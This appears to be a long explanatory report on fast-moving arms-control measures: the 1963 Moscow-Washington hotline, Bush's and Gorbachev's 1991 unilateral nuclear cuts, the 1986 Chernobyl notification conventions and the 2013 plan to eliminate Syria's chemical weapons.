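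In 1958, Thomas Schelling, the economist who helped define arms control, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested to officials in Washington that they set up a direct link with Moscow. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) describes what happened next. In 1960 Gorkin raised the idea with Khrushchev and with Kennedy, then a presidential candidate, and both expressed interest. Rusk advised Kennedy to propose a telephone line at his summit with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, but nobody raised it there. The Berlin crisis that summer revived the State Department's interest, and Khrushchev privately repeated that he was interested.

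The idea also had opponents in Washington. According to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*, a presidential task force recommended a hotline in 1961, but neither the military nor the State Department approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Rusk's advice, unless the department was divided or changed its position.

According to the narrative attached to the *Memorandum of Understanding*, the larger obstacle was that both governments had included the link in their plans for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate it from the rest. A telegraph line that both leaders wanted therefore had to wait for a disarmament agreement that had little chance of success.

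### Slow letters and public broadcasts

During the missile crisis, a private letter could take most of a day to get from one leader to the other. A messenger brought Khrushchev's letter of 26 October to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. The embassy dated its translation 7 p.m., but the text did not go to the White House until 4:15 the next morning, Moscow time (9:15 p.m. in Washington). That was about eleven and a half hours after the letter arrived and more than nine after the time on the translation.

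Khrushchev began using public radio to save time, broadcasting his next message on Radio Moscow on 27 October rather than waiting for the diplomatic channels (Simon and Simon 2020, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*). The public therefore learned of his demand about the missiles in Turkey as soon as Kennedy did. The message also contradicted the previous day's letter, and Kennedy's advisers had to guess what Moscow wanted.

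The next day Khrushchev also broadcast his agreement to withdraw the missiles from Cuba. The CIA's monitoring service, working with British partners, translated the broadcast and sent it to the White House before the diplomatic copy arrived, according to the CIA's *Message from Moscow*. Kennedy said he was replying to the broadcast because he did not yet have the official text (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). The White House released his answer at 4:35 p.m., about half an hour before the State Department cabled it to Moscow.

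A direct line would have saved most of the transmission time, but not the time needed for translation. Khrushchev could still have sent two contradictory letters, but Kennedy could have asked him privately which one he meant.

### Six months from proposal to signature

The American working paper of 12 December 1962 dealt with war by "Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". In Miller's summary, it argued that a government in a crisis could mistake an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate attack, and respond too quickly and too forcefully. A direct link would give the rival government a chance to explain first. The paper proposed keeping the link for emergencies, especially military crises moving too fast for normal diplomacy, but did not try to list every situation in which leaders might use it. It also separated the hotline from the disarmament plans.

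The Soviet Union took almost four months to answer, and its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, accepted on 5 April 1963. According to Miller, Washington was surprised and attributed the decision to the missile crisis. The crisis probably explains why Moscow wanted the line, but not why it accepted that week. Dobrynin's hostile message was worrying Kennedy at the time, and Moscow was about to protest against NATO's planned nuclear force. The Soviet government was evidently willing to keep the hotline separate from these disputes.

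Tsarapkin and his American counterpart, Charles Stelle, began private talks in Geneva on 9 April. Britain hinted that it wanted to take part, but American officials feared that France and others would ask for the same privilege, and that the hot line would become a "hot network" and lose much of its value, according to Papers Past's *U.S. Cool To U.K. "Hot Line" Interest*, a wire report from that week. The two delegates kept the talks bilateral, so no ally had a chance to delay them.

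On 8 June the State Department said the technical discussions seemed nearly complete (*Accord Near On Hot Line*, Papers Past). Stelle and Tsarapkin signed the memorandum on 20 June. In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy (1963) called the agreement a "limited but practical step forward in arms control and disarmament".

### What the two countries built

The main connection was a telegraph circuit from Washington to Moscow through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. It was duplex, so both sides could send at the same time. A radio circuit through Tangier, Morocco, let the operators at each end coordinate their work and could carry the leaders' messages if the cable failed.

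Each government wrote in its own language and left translation to the recipient. The United States therefore gave the Soviet Union four sets of English-language teleprinters and received four sets of Russian-language ones, each with a year's spare parts. The United States also sold the Soviets encoding machines. Each government prepared the key tapes needed to decode its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal the codes it used elsewhere.

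The hotline carried text. The red telephone is a myth that films such as *Dr. Strangelove* helped to spread. Rusk originally recommended a telephone, but officials came to think that talking could make a crisis worse. Simon and Simon list the officials' concerns: a leader might lose his temper, phrase something badly or decide too quickly, and an interpreter might make a mistake. Text gave both sides time to translate a message properly and think about the answer.

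The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and the Soviet one was in the Kremlin. On 30 August 1963 Washington sent the first test message, the "quick brown fox" sentence, which uses every letter of the alphabet. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* (2013), the American operators could not understand the Russian test message that came back.

### Why there was so little to argue about

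The hotline did not limit any weapons, so the armed forces had much less reason to object to it than to a test ban. It also avoided any dispute over inspectors, because each country ran its own terminal and no foreigner had to visit it. Operators tested the line every day, so both governments would soon know if it stopped working, and neither could gain much by secretly breaking the agreement.

Approval and money were not serious obstacles either. The memorandum took effect on the day the delegates signed it, without the Senate vote that the test ban needed. The two governments leased the telegraph circuit. The Soviet Union paid for the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the one from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the rest.

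The memorandum also required very little of either leader. Each government had to keep its end of the line working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither promised to send a warning, answer a message or tell the truth.

Later changes to the hotline suggest that the missile crisis still helped speed up the original agreement. FAS's *Hot Line Agreements* dates President Reagan's proposal to add fax machines to May 1983 and the resulting agreement to July 1984, after four rounds of talks. That took fourteen months, compared with just over six for the original hotline, although fax machines were no harder to verify than teleprinters. It also reports that satellite circuits agreed in September 1971 did not begin operating until January 1978. Relations were bad in 1983 too, but the leaders already had a working line and less reason to hurry.

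The fax link opened in 1986 and later replaced the teleprinters. Since January 2008 the two governments have used a dedicated computer network that carries email.

### The 1967 war and after

The line carried little besides tests and New Year greetings for almost four years. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020) lists Kennedy's assassination in November 1963 as its first use, but according to the State Department, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent the first substantive message on 5 June 1967. Israel had just gone to war with its Arab neighbours, several of which Moscow supported. Kosygin's message took twelve minutes to reach the Pentagon, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. McNamara, still defense secretary, then learned that the terminal was in his own building and had the line extended to the White House.

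Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 20 messages over the hotline in six days. The clearest success came on 8 June, after an attack on the USS *Liberty*, an American ship in the Mediterranean. Johnson told Kosygin that the American forces heading there were not a threat to Soviet ships, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Johnson also used the hotline to complain about Soviet press reports that American planes had joined the fighting. The Soviets checked with their own ships, found no evidence and stopped printing the reports, but Kosygin never told Johnson the result.

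On 10 June Kosygin used the hotline to threaten action, "including military", unless Israel stopped fighting. Johnson made no threats in his replies and told Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. But Miller, citing McNamara, reports that Johnson ordered the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The crisis eased that day, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights.

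The war also showed that leaders can exchange messages over the hotline faster than other sources can inform them. On 10 June a KGB officer had instructions to find out, over lunch with an American official, how Washington would react if the Soviet Union intervened. They met too late for the answer to affect the leaders' exchange. Simon and Simon conclude that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiating in a crisis, especially when ordinary diplomacy cannot keep up with it.

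By the late 1960s ordinary diplomatic channels were as fast as the hotline, yet leaders kept using it. In their 2020 article Simon and Simon argue that its main value had become symbolic, because a leader who chose the hotline was offering to treat a rival as trustworthy until the crisis passed. Their earlier study casts doubt on this, because it finds that Moscow gave the line no special diplomatic significance in 1967. American leaders also did not always use it to reassure Moscow. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recalled sending a hotline message during the 1971 war between India and Pakistan "to keep up the pressure". Jimmy Carter said his message about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan was the toughest he sent as president.

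### When one side does not answer

Having a hotline did not ensure that either leader would use it. In the three weeks before the 1967 war, as Egypt closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, neither Washington nor Moscow sent a message on it. Simon and Simon see this as part of a wider Soviet refusal to cooperate, since Moscow was also turning down other chances to negotiate.

China and the United States have had a line between their leaders since 1998, though American officials had suggested one as early as 1971. Their defence ministries agreed on a separate telephone link in 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. The Chinese ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for talks. If a government refuses calls to show its anger, the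 line is unavailable when a misunderstanding is most dangerous, and a US–China channel for AI incidents could fail in the same way.

Other hotlines have had similar trouble. The Arms Control Association reports that North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls in February 2016, after the South closed a jointly run industrial park, and did not answer again until January 2018. China and South Korea set up lines between their navies and air forces in 2008, but reportedly used them only a few times and never practised with them in a simulated crisis.

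The equipment may not survive a war, even if both sides want to talk. Desmond Ball, a strategic analyst whom Miller cites, warned in 1991 that the Moscow–Washington line could not keep working throughout a nuclear exchange, when leaders would need it to stop the fighting. Miller still considers hotlines worth having as an inexpensive precaution. Ball thought so too, and wanted the two governments to build a better one.

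## How did the 1991 initiatives cut arsenals without a treaty?

Bush was willing to make most of the nuclear cuts he announced in September 1991 even if the Soviet Union did nothing. Gorbachev replied eight days later with cuts of his own. Neither man had to negotiate a text, win a vote or admit an inspector, but this informal approach also left no way to prove later that either side had kept its word.

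### The coup and the scattered warheads

The coup began on 19 August, the day before eight republics were due to sign a treaty turning the Soviet Union into a looser confederation. At first, officials in Washington did not know whether Gorbachev, the plotters or the General Staff controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011).

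The coup failed, but the country kept breaking apart. Koch (2018), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, writes that by September Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all seemed likely to become independent and inherit the nuclear weapons on their territory. Short-range (tactical) weapons, which included artillery shells, land mines and warheads for small missiles, caused particular worry. The Soviet army had spread thousands of them over many bases, and they were smaller and easier to move than the warheads on long-range missiles.

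According to Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, the Popular Front of Azerbaijan, a loose opposition coalition with an armed wing, had already tried and failed to seize some nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. The Soviet military had started moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics but had not finished when Bush made his announcement.

### Three weeks of drafting

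Bush ordered a new disarmament proposal while on holiday in Kennebunkport, Maine. Reginald Bartholomew, an American under secretary of state, later told Gorbachev's ally Alexander Yakovlev that Bush had come up with the idea himself and put it to Scowcroft after the coup, according to Yakovlev's note of their meeting (National Security Archive, *Main Content of the Conversation*, 1991). Bartholomew had reason to flatter his president, but the pace of the work fits his account. Officials put the package together in about three weeks because they thought a treaty would take too long.

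Many of the cuts Bush announced in September 1991 had already been proposed. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought nuclear artillery was a waste of money and had tried to get rid of it, but the Army and the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, opposed him. In 1990 Bush had cancelled a new short-range missile and new artillery warheads for Europe. Earlier in September 1991, the Senate had voted against paying for two mobile long-range missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, and Bush cancelled all three in his speech.

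After the coup, the Joint Chiefs offered more than Bush announced. According to Sokov and Potter, the Chiefs' first package would have eliminated every tactical nuclear weapon at sea. Civilians in Cheney's office insisted on keeping many of the warheads for ship-launched cruise missiles in storage, and the United States did not decide to retire them until 2010. The State Department took no part until the last moment.

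Allies learned of the plan on the day of the speech, 27 September. Bush sent letters that morning, then telephoned the leaders of France, Britain and Germany, as well as Gorbachev and Yeltsin. The White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991) records a 28-minute call with Gorbachev, who checked that Bush was acting unilaterally and asking the Soviet Union to consider steps of its own. Gorbachev said that he could answer only in principle because so much needed clarifying, but that his answer was positive. He offered to say so on the Soviet evening news.

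### What the presidents pledged

An American team flew to Moscow to explain the initiative and press for a favourable reply. It landed around midday on 5 October, and soon afterwards the Foreign Ministry gave the team's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would make that evening. A small group from the Soviet defence and foreign ministries had prepared the response. Koch writes that it was quicker and broader than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted. The table lists the main pledges, with Yeltsin's additions of 29 January 1992.

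| Weapons | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all: about 1,700 in Europe and 400 in the United States | Destroy all | Repeats the pledge |
| Nuclear land mines | No pledge | Destroy all | Repeats the pledge |
| Air-defence warheads | No pledge | Move all to central storage and destroy a portion | Destroy half |
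| Naval tactical weapons | Remove all from surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy about half | Remove all; destroy some | Destroy one-third |
| Tactical weapons for other aircraft | Cancel a planned missile | Store all if the United States does the same | Destroy half |
| Long-range bombers | End alert | End alert | Stop producing two types |
| Land-based long-range missiles | Take 450 off alert; cancel mobile programmes | Take 503 off alert; keep rail-based missiles in garrison | Largely repeats earlier pledges |
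| Missile submarines | No pledge | Retire three, besides three already retired | Cut patrols further, after halving them |

The Air Force took its bombers off alert the day after Bush's speech. They had stood ready around the clock for 35 years.

Bush's second round, on 28 January 1992, dealt only with long-range weapons. He capped B-2 bomber production at 20 aircraft, stopped producing the Peacekeeper missile and a new submarine missile warhead, and ended purchases of advanced cruise missiles. Yeltsin responded the next day. He had apparently received more notice than Gorbachev had.

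Many of the pledges on long-range weapons required little sacrifice. The 503 Soviet missiles carried 1,154 warheads, according to a paper that Gorbachev handed Bush on 29 October, reproduced in *Excerpt from the Anatoly S. Chernyaev Diary* (1991). But 326 of the missiles were ageing single-warhead models, and Soviet officials said 126 of those were already off alert, according to the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Analysis of Soviet President Gorbachev's Responses to President Bush's Initiatives* (1991). The agency judged that Moscow had agreed quickly to steps with minimal effect on its overall strategic strength. Gorbachev also promised to cut to 5,000 long-range warheads, 1,000 below the limit in the new Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START). Koch thinks the Soviet Union could not have sustained 6,000 anyway. Bush made similar choices, since START already required the United States to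 eliminate the missiles he took off alert.

### How START differed

The two countries had negotiated START on and off since 1982 and signed it on 31 July 1991, less than three weeks before the coup. It limited the Soviet Union to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers, about a third fewer warheads than it had at its peak. The treaty took effect only in December 1994. By then the United States had cut its whole stockpile, including short-range weapons, from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979, a fall that Koch attributes largely to the initiatives.

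START took so long partly because its limits affected the balance between the two sides' main forces. Both governments said they wanted strategic stability, which roughly means that neither side would gain by striking first. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that they held competing versions of this idea and used them to advance competing agendas.

The same dispute arose in Moscow on 6 October, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of the Main Content of Consultations* (1991). The Americans wanted to eliminate all land-based missiles with multiple warheads, which they considered the most destabilising. General Ladygin, of the Soviet delegation, replied that the United States already had twice as many warheads on submarines and three times as many on bombers. Eliminating the land-based missiles would turn roughly equal totals into a two-to-one American advantage.

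Paired announcements could not settle that dispute because Moscow wanted concessions on the American submarine force in return. Bush went back to negotiating a treaty, and he and Yeltsin signed START II about a year after the second round of initiatives, but it never took effect. The pledges on tactical weapons avoided such a dispute because neither side treated those weapons as part of the strategic balance.

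### How a unilateral reciprocal measure works

One government announces a cut and begins to make it, while naming the steps it would like the other to take. The other government chooses which steps to match and may add some of its own. Officials then meet to explain what each side intends, without bargaining over it. In Moscow, Bartholomew told the deputy foreign minister, Aleksei Obukhov, that the United States did not want to negotiate over unilateral measures. He offered regular information on when and how the United States would destroy its weapons and expected the same from the Soviet side.

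The decision to go first can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a weapon has a military value of *c* to its owner, and giving it up brings a benefit *b* whatever the rival does, in money saved or accidents avoided. If the rival matches the cut, the owner gains a further *v*, and the chance of this is *p*. Going first is then worthwhile when

b + pv > c

If *b* alone is larger than *c*, the first government gains even if the rival cheats, so it doesn't need the inspections that slow other agreements. If *b* is smaller, the government's decision depends on how much it trusts the rival.

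Koch reports that American officials were fully prepared to carry out the cuts alone, and that only the proposed talks and the treaty on multiple-warhead missiles needed Soviet participation. Nuclear artillery was easy to cut because Soviet forces had moved out of range of the American land-based tactical weapons in Europe after the Warsaw Pact began to dissolve. Several American commanders also thought advanced conventional weapons could do much of the same work.

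But the Pentagon still wanted nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe. When Obukhov suggested that both sides put such weapons in central storage, Bartholomew said the Pentagon would receive the idea "without much joy", though he was personally intrigued. Later that month NATO announced that it would greatly reduce its stock, and the press reported a cut of about half, from 1,400 bombs to 700.

This method let the United States refuse to give up anything it wanted to keep. Gorbachev had proposed eliminating all naval tactical weapons, but Bartholomew answered that keeping some served international stability. Gorbachev also stopped nuclear tests for a year and hoped others would join him. On the second day of talks, the Pentagon's Stephen Hadley said the United States needed a modest test programme for as long as it had nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Record of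 the Main Content of the Consultations* (1991).

Gorbachev also offered to negotiate a legally binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. Sokov and Potter say the United States was not prepared to start such talks, and the Soviet Union dissolved that December. Bush had good reason not to delay the withdrawals for a treaty, but he could have made the cuts first and negotiated verification afterwards. Announcing the cuts also let Bush avoid a Senate vote, and Sokov and Potter count avoiding such votes among the general advantages of informal arms control.

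### What each side carried out

The United States removed its ground-launched nuclear weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991 and from Europe by mid-1992, when the Navy also finished withdrawing its tactical weapons. Destroying them took much longer, because only one American plant, Pantex in Texas, could dismantle warheads. The government had planned to finish by 1998, but it extended the deadline twice and finished in 2003.

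By the spring of 1992, within about eight months of the coup, the Soviet and then Russian military had moved its tactical weapons out of Ukraine and Belarus, which was the result Washington most needed. The American pledges may have helped. Koch suggests that the republics would more readily give up weapons that Moscow had promised to destroy under an arrangement with the United States than weapons that would simply join the Russian arsenal. American officials also lobbied the republics directly. Bartholomew told representatives of Ukraine and Kazakhstan that the United States did not want several new nuclear powers.

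The fate of the weapons inside Russia is much less certain. In November 1991 the CIA estimated that Gorbachev's pledges would destroy almost 75 per cent of Soviet tactical warheads, but doubted that he could carry them out, according to an assessment excerpted by the Center for History and New Media. The paper Gorbachev gave Bush set deadlines of 1995 for naval weapons, 1996 for air-defence warheads, 1998 for mines, and 2000 for artillery shells and tactical missile warheads, but Russia missed the 2000 deadline.

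In 2004 Russian diplomats said that their country had cut its tactical arsenal by 75 per cent and had almost finished the reductions. Six months later Russia declared that the pledges no longer bound it and had been a gesture of goodwill. Yet the cuts apparently continued. In 2007 General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, who ran the directorate that guards Russia's warheads, said the country had finished eliminating its warheads for ground-launched weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Russia probably completed its pledges two or three years after disowning them. In February 2018 the Russian foreign ministry reversed itself and called the initiatives "fully relevant".

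### What nobody could check

The 75 per cent figure means little, because Russia never said how many weapons it had started with. Sokov and Potter cite an unofficial estimate, which they consider authoritative, that the Soviet Union had almost 22,000 tactical weapons in 1991. On that estimate, about 5,000 would have remained in the early 2000s, including those awaiting dismantlement. Estimates of the initiatives' combined effect also differ. NTI says they led to the withdrawal of perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons, while Sokov and Potter credit them with reductions of at least 25,000.

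The two governments also disagreed about what "central storage" meant for the surviving weapons. American officials meant places far from the bases where ships, aircraft and missiles could pick the weapons up. Russian officials meant any site run by Verkhovtsev's directorate, and many of those sites were on the bases themselves. Verkhovtsev said in 2007 that Russia no longer kept tactical weapons on its ships and submarines but could put them back if necessary. Treaty negotiators would very probably have discovered the difference, because they would have had to agree on a list of sites.

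At first the two sides sent each other detailed progress reports, but the Russian reports gradually became less informative and the exchange eventually stopped. Russia and NATO began sharing percentages in a joint council in 1997, but stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. Satellites could not replace these exchanges. The US Air Force left several hundred chopped-up B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert for months so that Russian satellites could photograph them, but satellites cannot count artillery shells in a bunker.

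Newer Russian weapons have made the old pledges harder to interpret. The land-based Iskander missile and several sea-launched cruise missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and some of their bases have nuclear storage sites. In 2018 Sokov and Potter saw no reason to think these missiles carried nuclear warheads in peacetime, though they could not rule it out. In June 2023 President Putin said Russia had sent tactical nuclear warheads to Belarus. The Russian military had removed the Soviet ones from there in 1992.

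### Why Bush acted

Fuhrmann and Early (2008), in *Following START*, worked out what five theories would have predicted about arms control at the end of the Cold War and compared the predictions with events. The theories were realism, neorealism, bureaucratic politics, expected utility and prospect theory. Prospect theory explained the most, and they found that a full account had to include Bush himself.

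The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in prospect theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point and accept more risk to avoid a loss. If Bush saw the break-up of central control over Soviet warheads as a loss already under way, the theory predicts that he would risk a large cut without a guarantee that the Soviets would reciprocate.

Bush's behaviour partly supports this. He was a methodical president whose administration had begun by pausing the START talks for a review, and he left the old proposals on tactical weapons largely alone until the coup. But the inequality above predicts the same timing without assuming he had any special attitude to losses, because the coup raised *v* by making Soviet cuts far more valuable to the United States.

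The risks to the United States may also have been smaller than Fuhrmann and Early suggest when they call them significant. Bush kept the bombs in Europe and his submarine missiles, and put the ship-launched cruise missiles in storage. He could have put the bombers back on alert. The case for prospect theory would be stronger if he had given up something he still valued for a poor chance of a return, but it is hard to find such an item in the package.

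Bureaucratic politics explains the contents of the initiatives better than their timing. Cheney's civilian staff saved the cruise missile warheads. The Army had protected its artillery shells from Powell before the coup but lost them afterward, and only the president's order seems to account for that. Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, likewise argues that leadership mattered and that the cuts did not simply follow from Soviet collapse or domestic politics.

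### Whether it could happen again

Soviet weakness helped. Moscow needed the savings more than Washington did, and Gorbachev wanted to raise his standing with Bush while his position at home was crumbling. Koch reports that many Russian officials now see the initiatives as an unpleasant reminder of that time, and she thought a return to the method was unlikely.

Even in October 1991, though, the Soviet government could refuse proposals it thought would hurt it. American delegates described its reaction to the proposed ban on multiple-warhead land missiles as uniformly and strongly negative. It accepted cuts in weapons that were expensive, hard to guard or already being phased out, much as Bush had done. Its weakness led it to accept more cuts and reply faster, but a stronger government could also have weapons it was willing to give up.

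American presidents have tried at least twice since then to arrange cuts with Russia without a treaty. In November 2001 George W. Bush told Putin that he would cut the American arsenal by two-thirds and suggested doing it without a formal agreement, citing his father's example. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a binding treaty. They compromised on the short Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 long-range warheads and had no verification provisions. In 2013 Barack Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limit in New START, the treaty then in force, by about a third. He hoped to avoid needing Senate approval, but Russia refused to discuss lower limits without also discussing missile defence and long-range conventional weapons.

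Sokov and Potter expected Moscow to be the main obstacle to any new round, because it prefers binding agreements and mistrusts informal ones. Several of the pledges they suggested in 2018 were modest, such as having military aircraft keep their transponders on over the Baltic and Black Seas to avoid collisions.

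## Which later shocks produced binding rules within months?

Governments adopted binding rules five months after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident and 37 days after the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, Syria. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had taken nine months from the missile crisis to signature. In both later cases, an international agency was already working on the subject, and most of the rules existed in some form before the shock.

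| | Chernobyl conventions | Syria's chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Shock | 26 April 1986 | 21 August 2013 |
| First serious proposal | 1960s for a treaty on emergency help; revived in 1981 | No single date; the underlying treaty opened for signature in 1993 |
| Final talks | 21 July–15 August 1986 | 12–14 September 2013 |
| Adoption | 26 September 1986 | 14 September (framework), 27 September (binding decisions) |
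| Time since the shock | 5 months | 24 days, then 37 days |
| Negotiating time | 26 days | 3 days |

### Guidelines that nobody had to follow

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, spread radioactive material across much of Europe, but the Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected high radiation. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it, according to The Option Space, an online newsletter.

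No worldwide treaty obliged a government to warn others of a nuclear accident. The IAEA had worked on a treaty about emergency help in the 1960s but had given up. The United States tried again after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *International Response to Nuclear Power Reactor Safety Concerns* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office, says American officials wanted to settle in advance whether a country that sent engineers to a damaged reactor could be sued if their advice went wrong, who would direct the engineers, and who would pay them.

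In 1981 the United States proposed a convention on these points. Experts from 31 countries met the following June and accepted the substance, but recommended guidelines because a treaty could take too long. The IAEA published guidelines on assistance in January 1984 and on warning neighbouring countries in January 1985. In September 1985, seven months before Chernobyl, the auditors reported that, according to the State Department, many governments thought a treaty would intrude on their domestic affairs. The department told them it saw "no prospect of an imminent change".

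Much of the substance of the new warning rules came from the second set of guidelines, the IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Under these guidelines, governments should report a release of radioactive material that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The 1986 convention uses the same test. Both texts call for governments to report the time and nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather data needed to forecast its path, and the protective measures taken. Both also call for governments to name contacts who can answer at any hour.

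### Four weeks in Vienna

In early May 1986 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, went to Moscow and became the first foreigner to inspect the Chernobyl site, which he viewed from the air. On 21 May the agency's Board of Governors decided to convene experts to draft two agreements, one on notification and one on assistance. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July, worked from drafts the agency's staff had prepared, and finished on 15 August.

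The experts' hardest dispute was about nuclear weapons. The record of the final session, published in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), shows that many countries wanted a duty to report any accident that could spread radiation abroad, including one involving a weapon or a weapons test. The American expert said that until the day before, he had been instructed to oppose any mention of weapons, even an implicit one. The compromise was a short article under which governments "may notify" others of accidents that the convention does not otherwise cover. The American, Soviet, British and Chinese experts indicated that their governments would do so voluntarily.

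The IAEA's General Conference adopted the notification and assistance conventions on 26 September 1986. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* calls this a speed record for preparing and approving agreements between governments. The entry rules also helped, since each convention took effect 30 days after three states had agreed to it, and a state could agree by signature alone. The notification convention took effect on 27 October and the assistance convention the following February.

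The Option Space argues that without the IAEA the work would probably have taken years. The Soviet Union was already a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference organised by its rivals, and the agency already employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. This convincingly explains the speed, but the same agency, with many of the same members, had failed to get a treaty between 1981 and 1985. The American expert said in Vienna that governments had not been ready until the last few months. Chernobyl made governments willing to accept as law much of what they had previously accepted only as advice, and the IAEA made it possible to do so in one summer.

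### What the conventions left out

The rule the experts adopted lets a government decide for itself whether the release from an accident could matter abroad. Several experts thought this was too vague. The Swiss expert proposed a duty to notify whenever a government took steps to protect its own population from radiation, and the Dutch expert wanted similar wording. Under the Swiss proposal, the evacuation of Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, would have required a warning on 27 April, the day before the Swedes noticed anything. Under the adopted rule, Soviet officials could still have argued that day that they did not expect harm abroad.

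The notification convention covers military reactors, which was new for a treaty open to all countries, but it permits countries to report weapons accidents without requiring them to. India's expert said the conventions had "congenital defects" because some countries could avoid a discipline that everyone else had to accept. Berthold Moser, an Austrian lawyer writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), calls the lack of a requirement for weapons accidents regrettable but understandable, since nuclear-armed states would not submit their weapons to international rules.

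Under the assistance convention, a country that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to help. It can also ask for reimbursement, and Luxembourg's expert objected that a state could cause an accident and then charge its victims for assistance. Neither convention gives those victims a right to compensation. Argentina's expert complained that the group had also dropped an article requiring affected countries to share their radiation measurements, which would have helped others track the cloud.

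The largest omission was reactor safety. Neither convention requires a safer design, better training or an independent regulator, although the Chernobyl reactor's design had contributed to the disaster. Governments did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety until June 1994, eight years after the accident. It covers only civil power plants on land, and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports every three years rather than on penalties. A duty to warn requires almost nothing of a government until it has an accident, whereas safety rules can mean rebuilding or closing reactors. Like the 1963 hotline, the notification convention demanded little in normal times, but it also obliged governments to send a warning.

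### Ghouta and the threat of force

On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in the opposition-held suburbs of Ghouta, outside Damascus. President Obama blamed the Syrian government and threatened air strikes. On 9 September the US secretary of state, John Kerry, said that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid an attack by surrendering his chemical weapons, but that Assad was not about to do so. Russia, Assad's main protector, took up the idea at once, and Syria accepted it.

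Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, announced a plan in Geneva on 14 September after three days of negotiations (Al-Monitor, 2013). Lavrov said he had not spoken with Syrian officials while he was there. The two governments based the plan on a "universal matrix" that their national security staffs had developed in earlier consultations, according to the text reproduced in the OPCW's *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013).

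Obama said the plan had emerged "only with a credible threat of U.S. military action" (Common Dreams, 2013). The Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Russian Joint Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013) argued that the weapons had become a liability to Assad, who could avoid strikes only by giving them up. The timing supports this, because Syria had spent 16 years outside the treaty banning chemical weapons and then joined it within a week of Kerry's remark.

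The credibility of the threat by then is less clear. The British parliament had voted against taking part in strikes, and the US Congress had not approved them. Assad may have responded mainly to Russian pressure, but that pressure probably depended on the threat, because Russia also wanted to prevent an American attack.

### A treaty and inspectors already in place

The framework was short because it relied on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 after decades of diplomacy. The convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons, and its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). It also lets the OPCW's Executive Council set a special timetable for destroying the weapons of countries that join late. Kerry and Lavrov therefore did not need to define a chemical weapon or create an inspectorate.

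Syria deposited its papers for joining the convention on the day of the Geneva announcement. It had one week to list its weapons and facilities, instead of the usual 30 days. The plan set these target dates:

| Step | Target |
|---|---|
| Syria lists its chemicals, munitions and sites | Within a week |
| OPCW completes first inspections of declared sites | November 2013 |
| Syria's equipment for making chemical weapons and filling munitions is gone | November 2013 |
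| All remaining material and equipment is gone | First half of 2014 |

The framework only stated what the two governments intended. Horner reported in *Plan Set to Rid Syria of Chemical Arms* that the OPCW's Executive Council approved a destruction plan on 27 September and the UN Security Council unanimously endorsed it a few hours later. These two decisions, together with Syria's membership of the convention, made the obligations binding.

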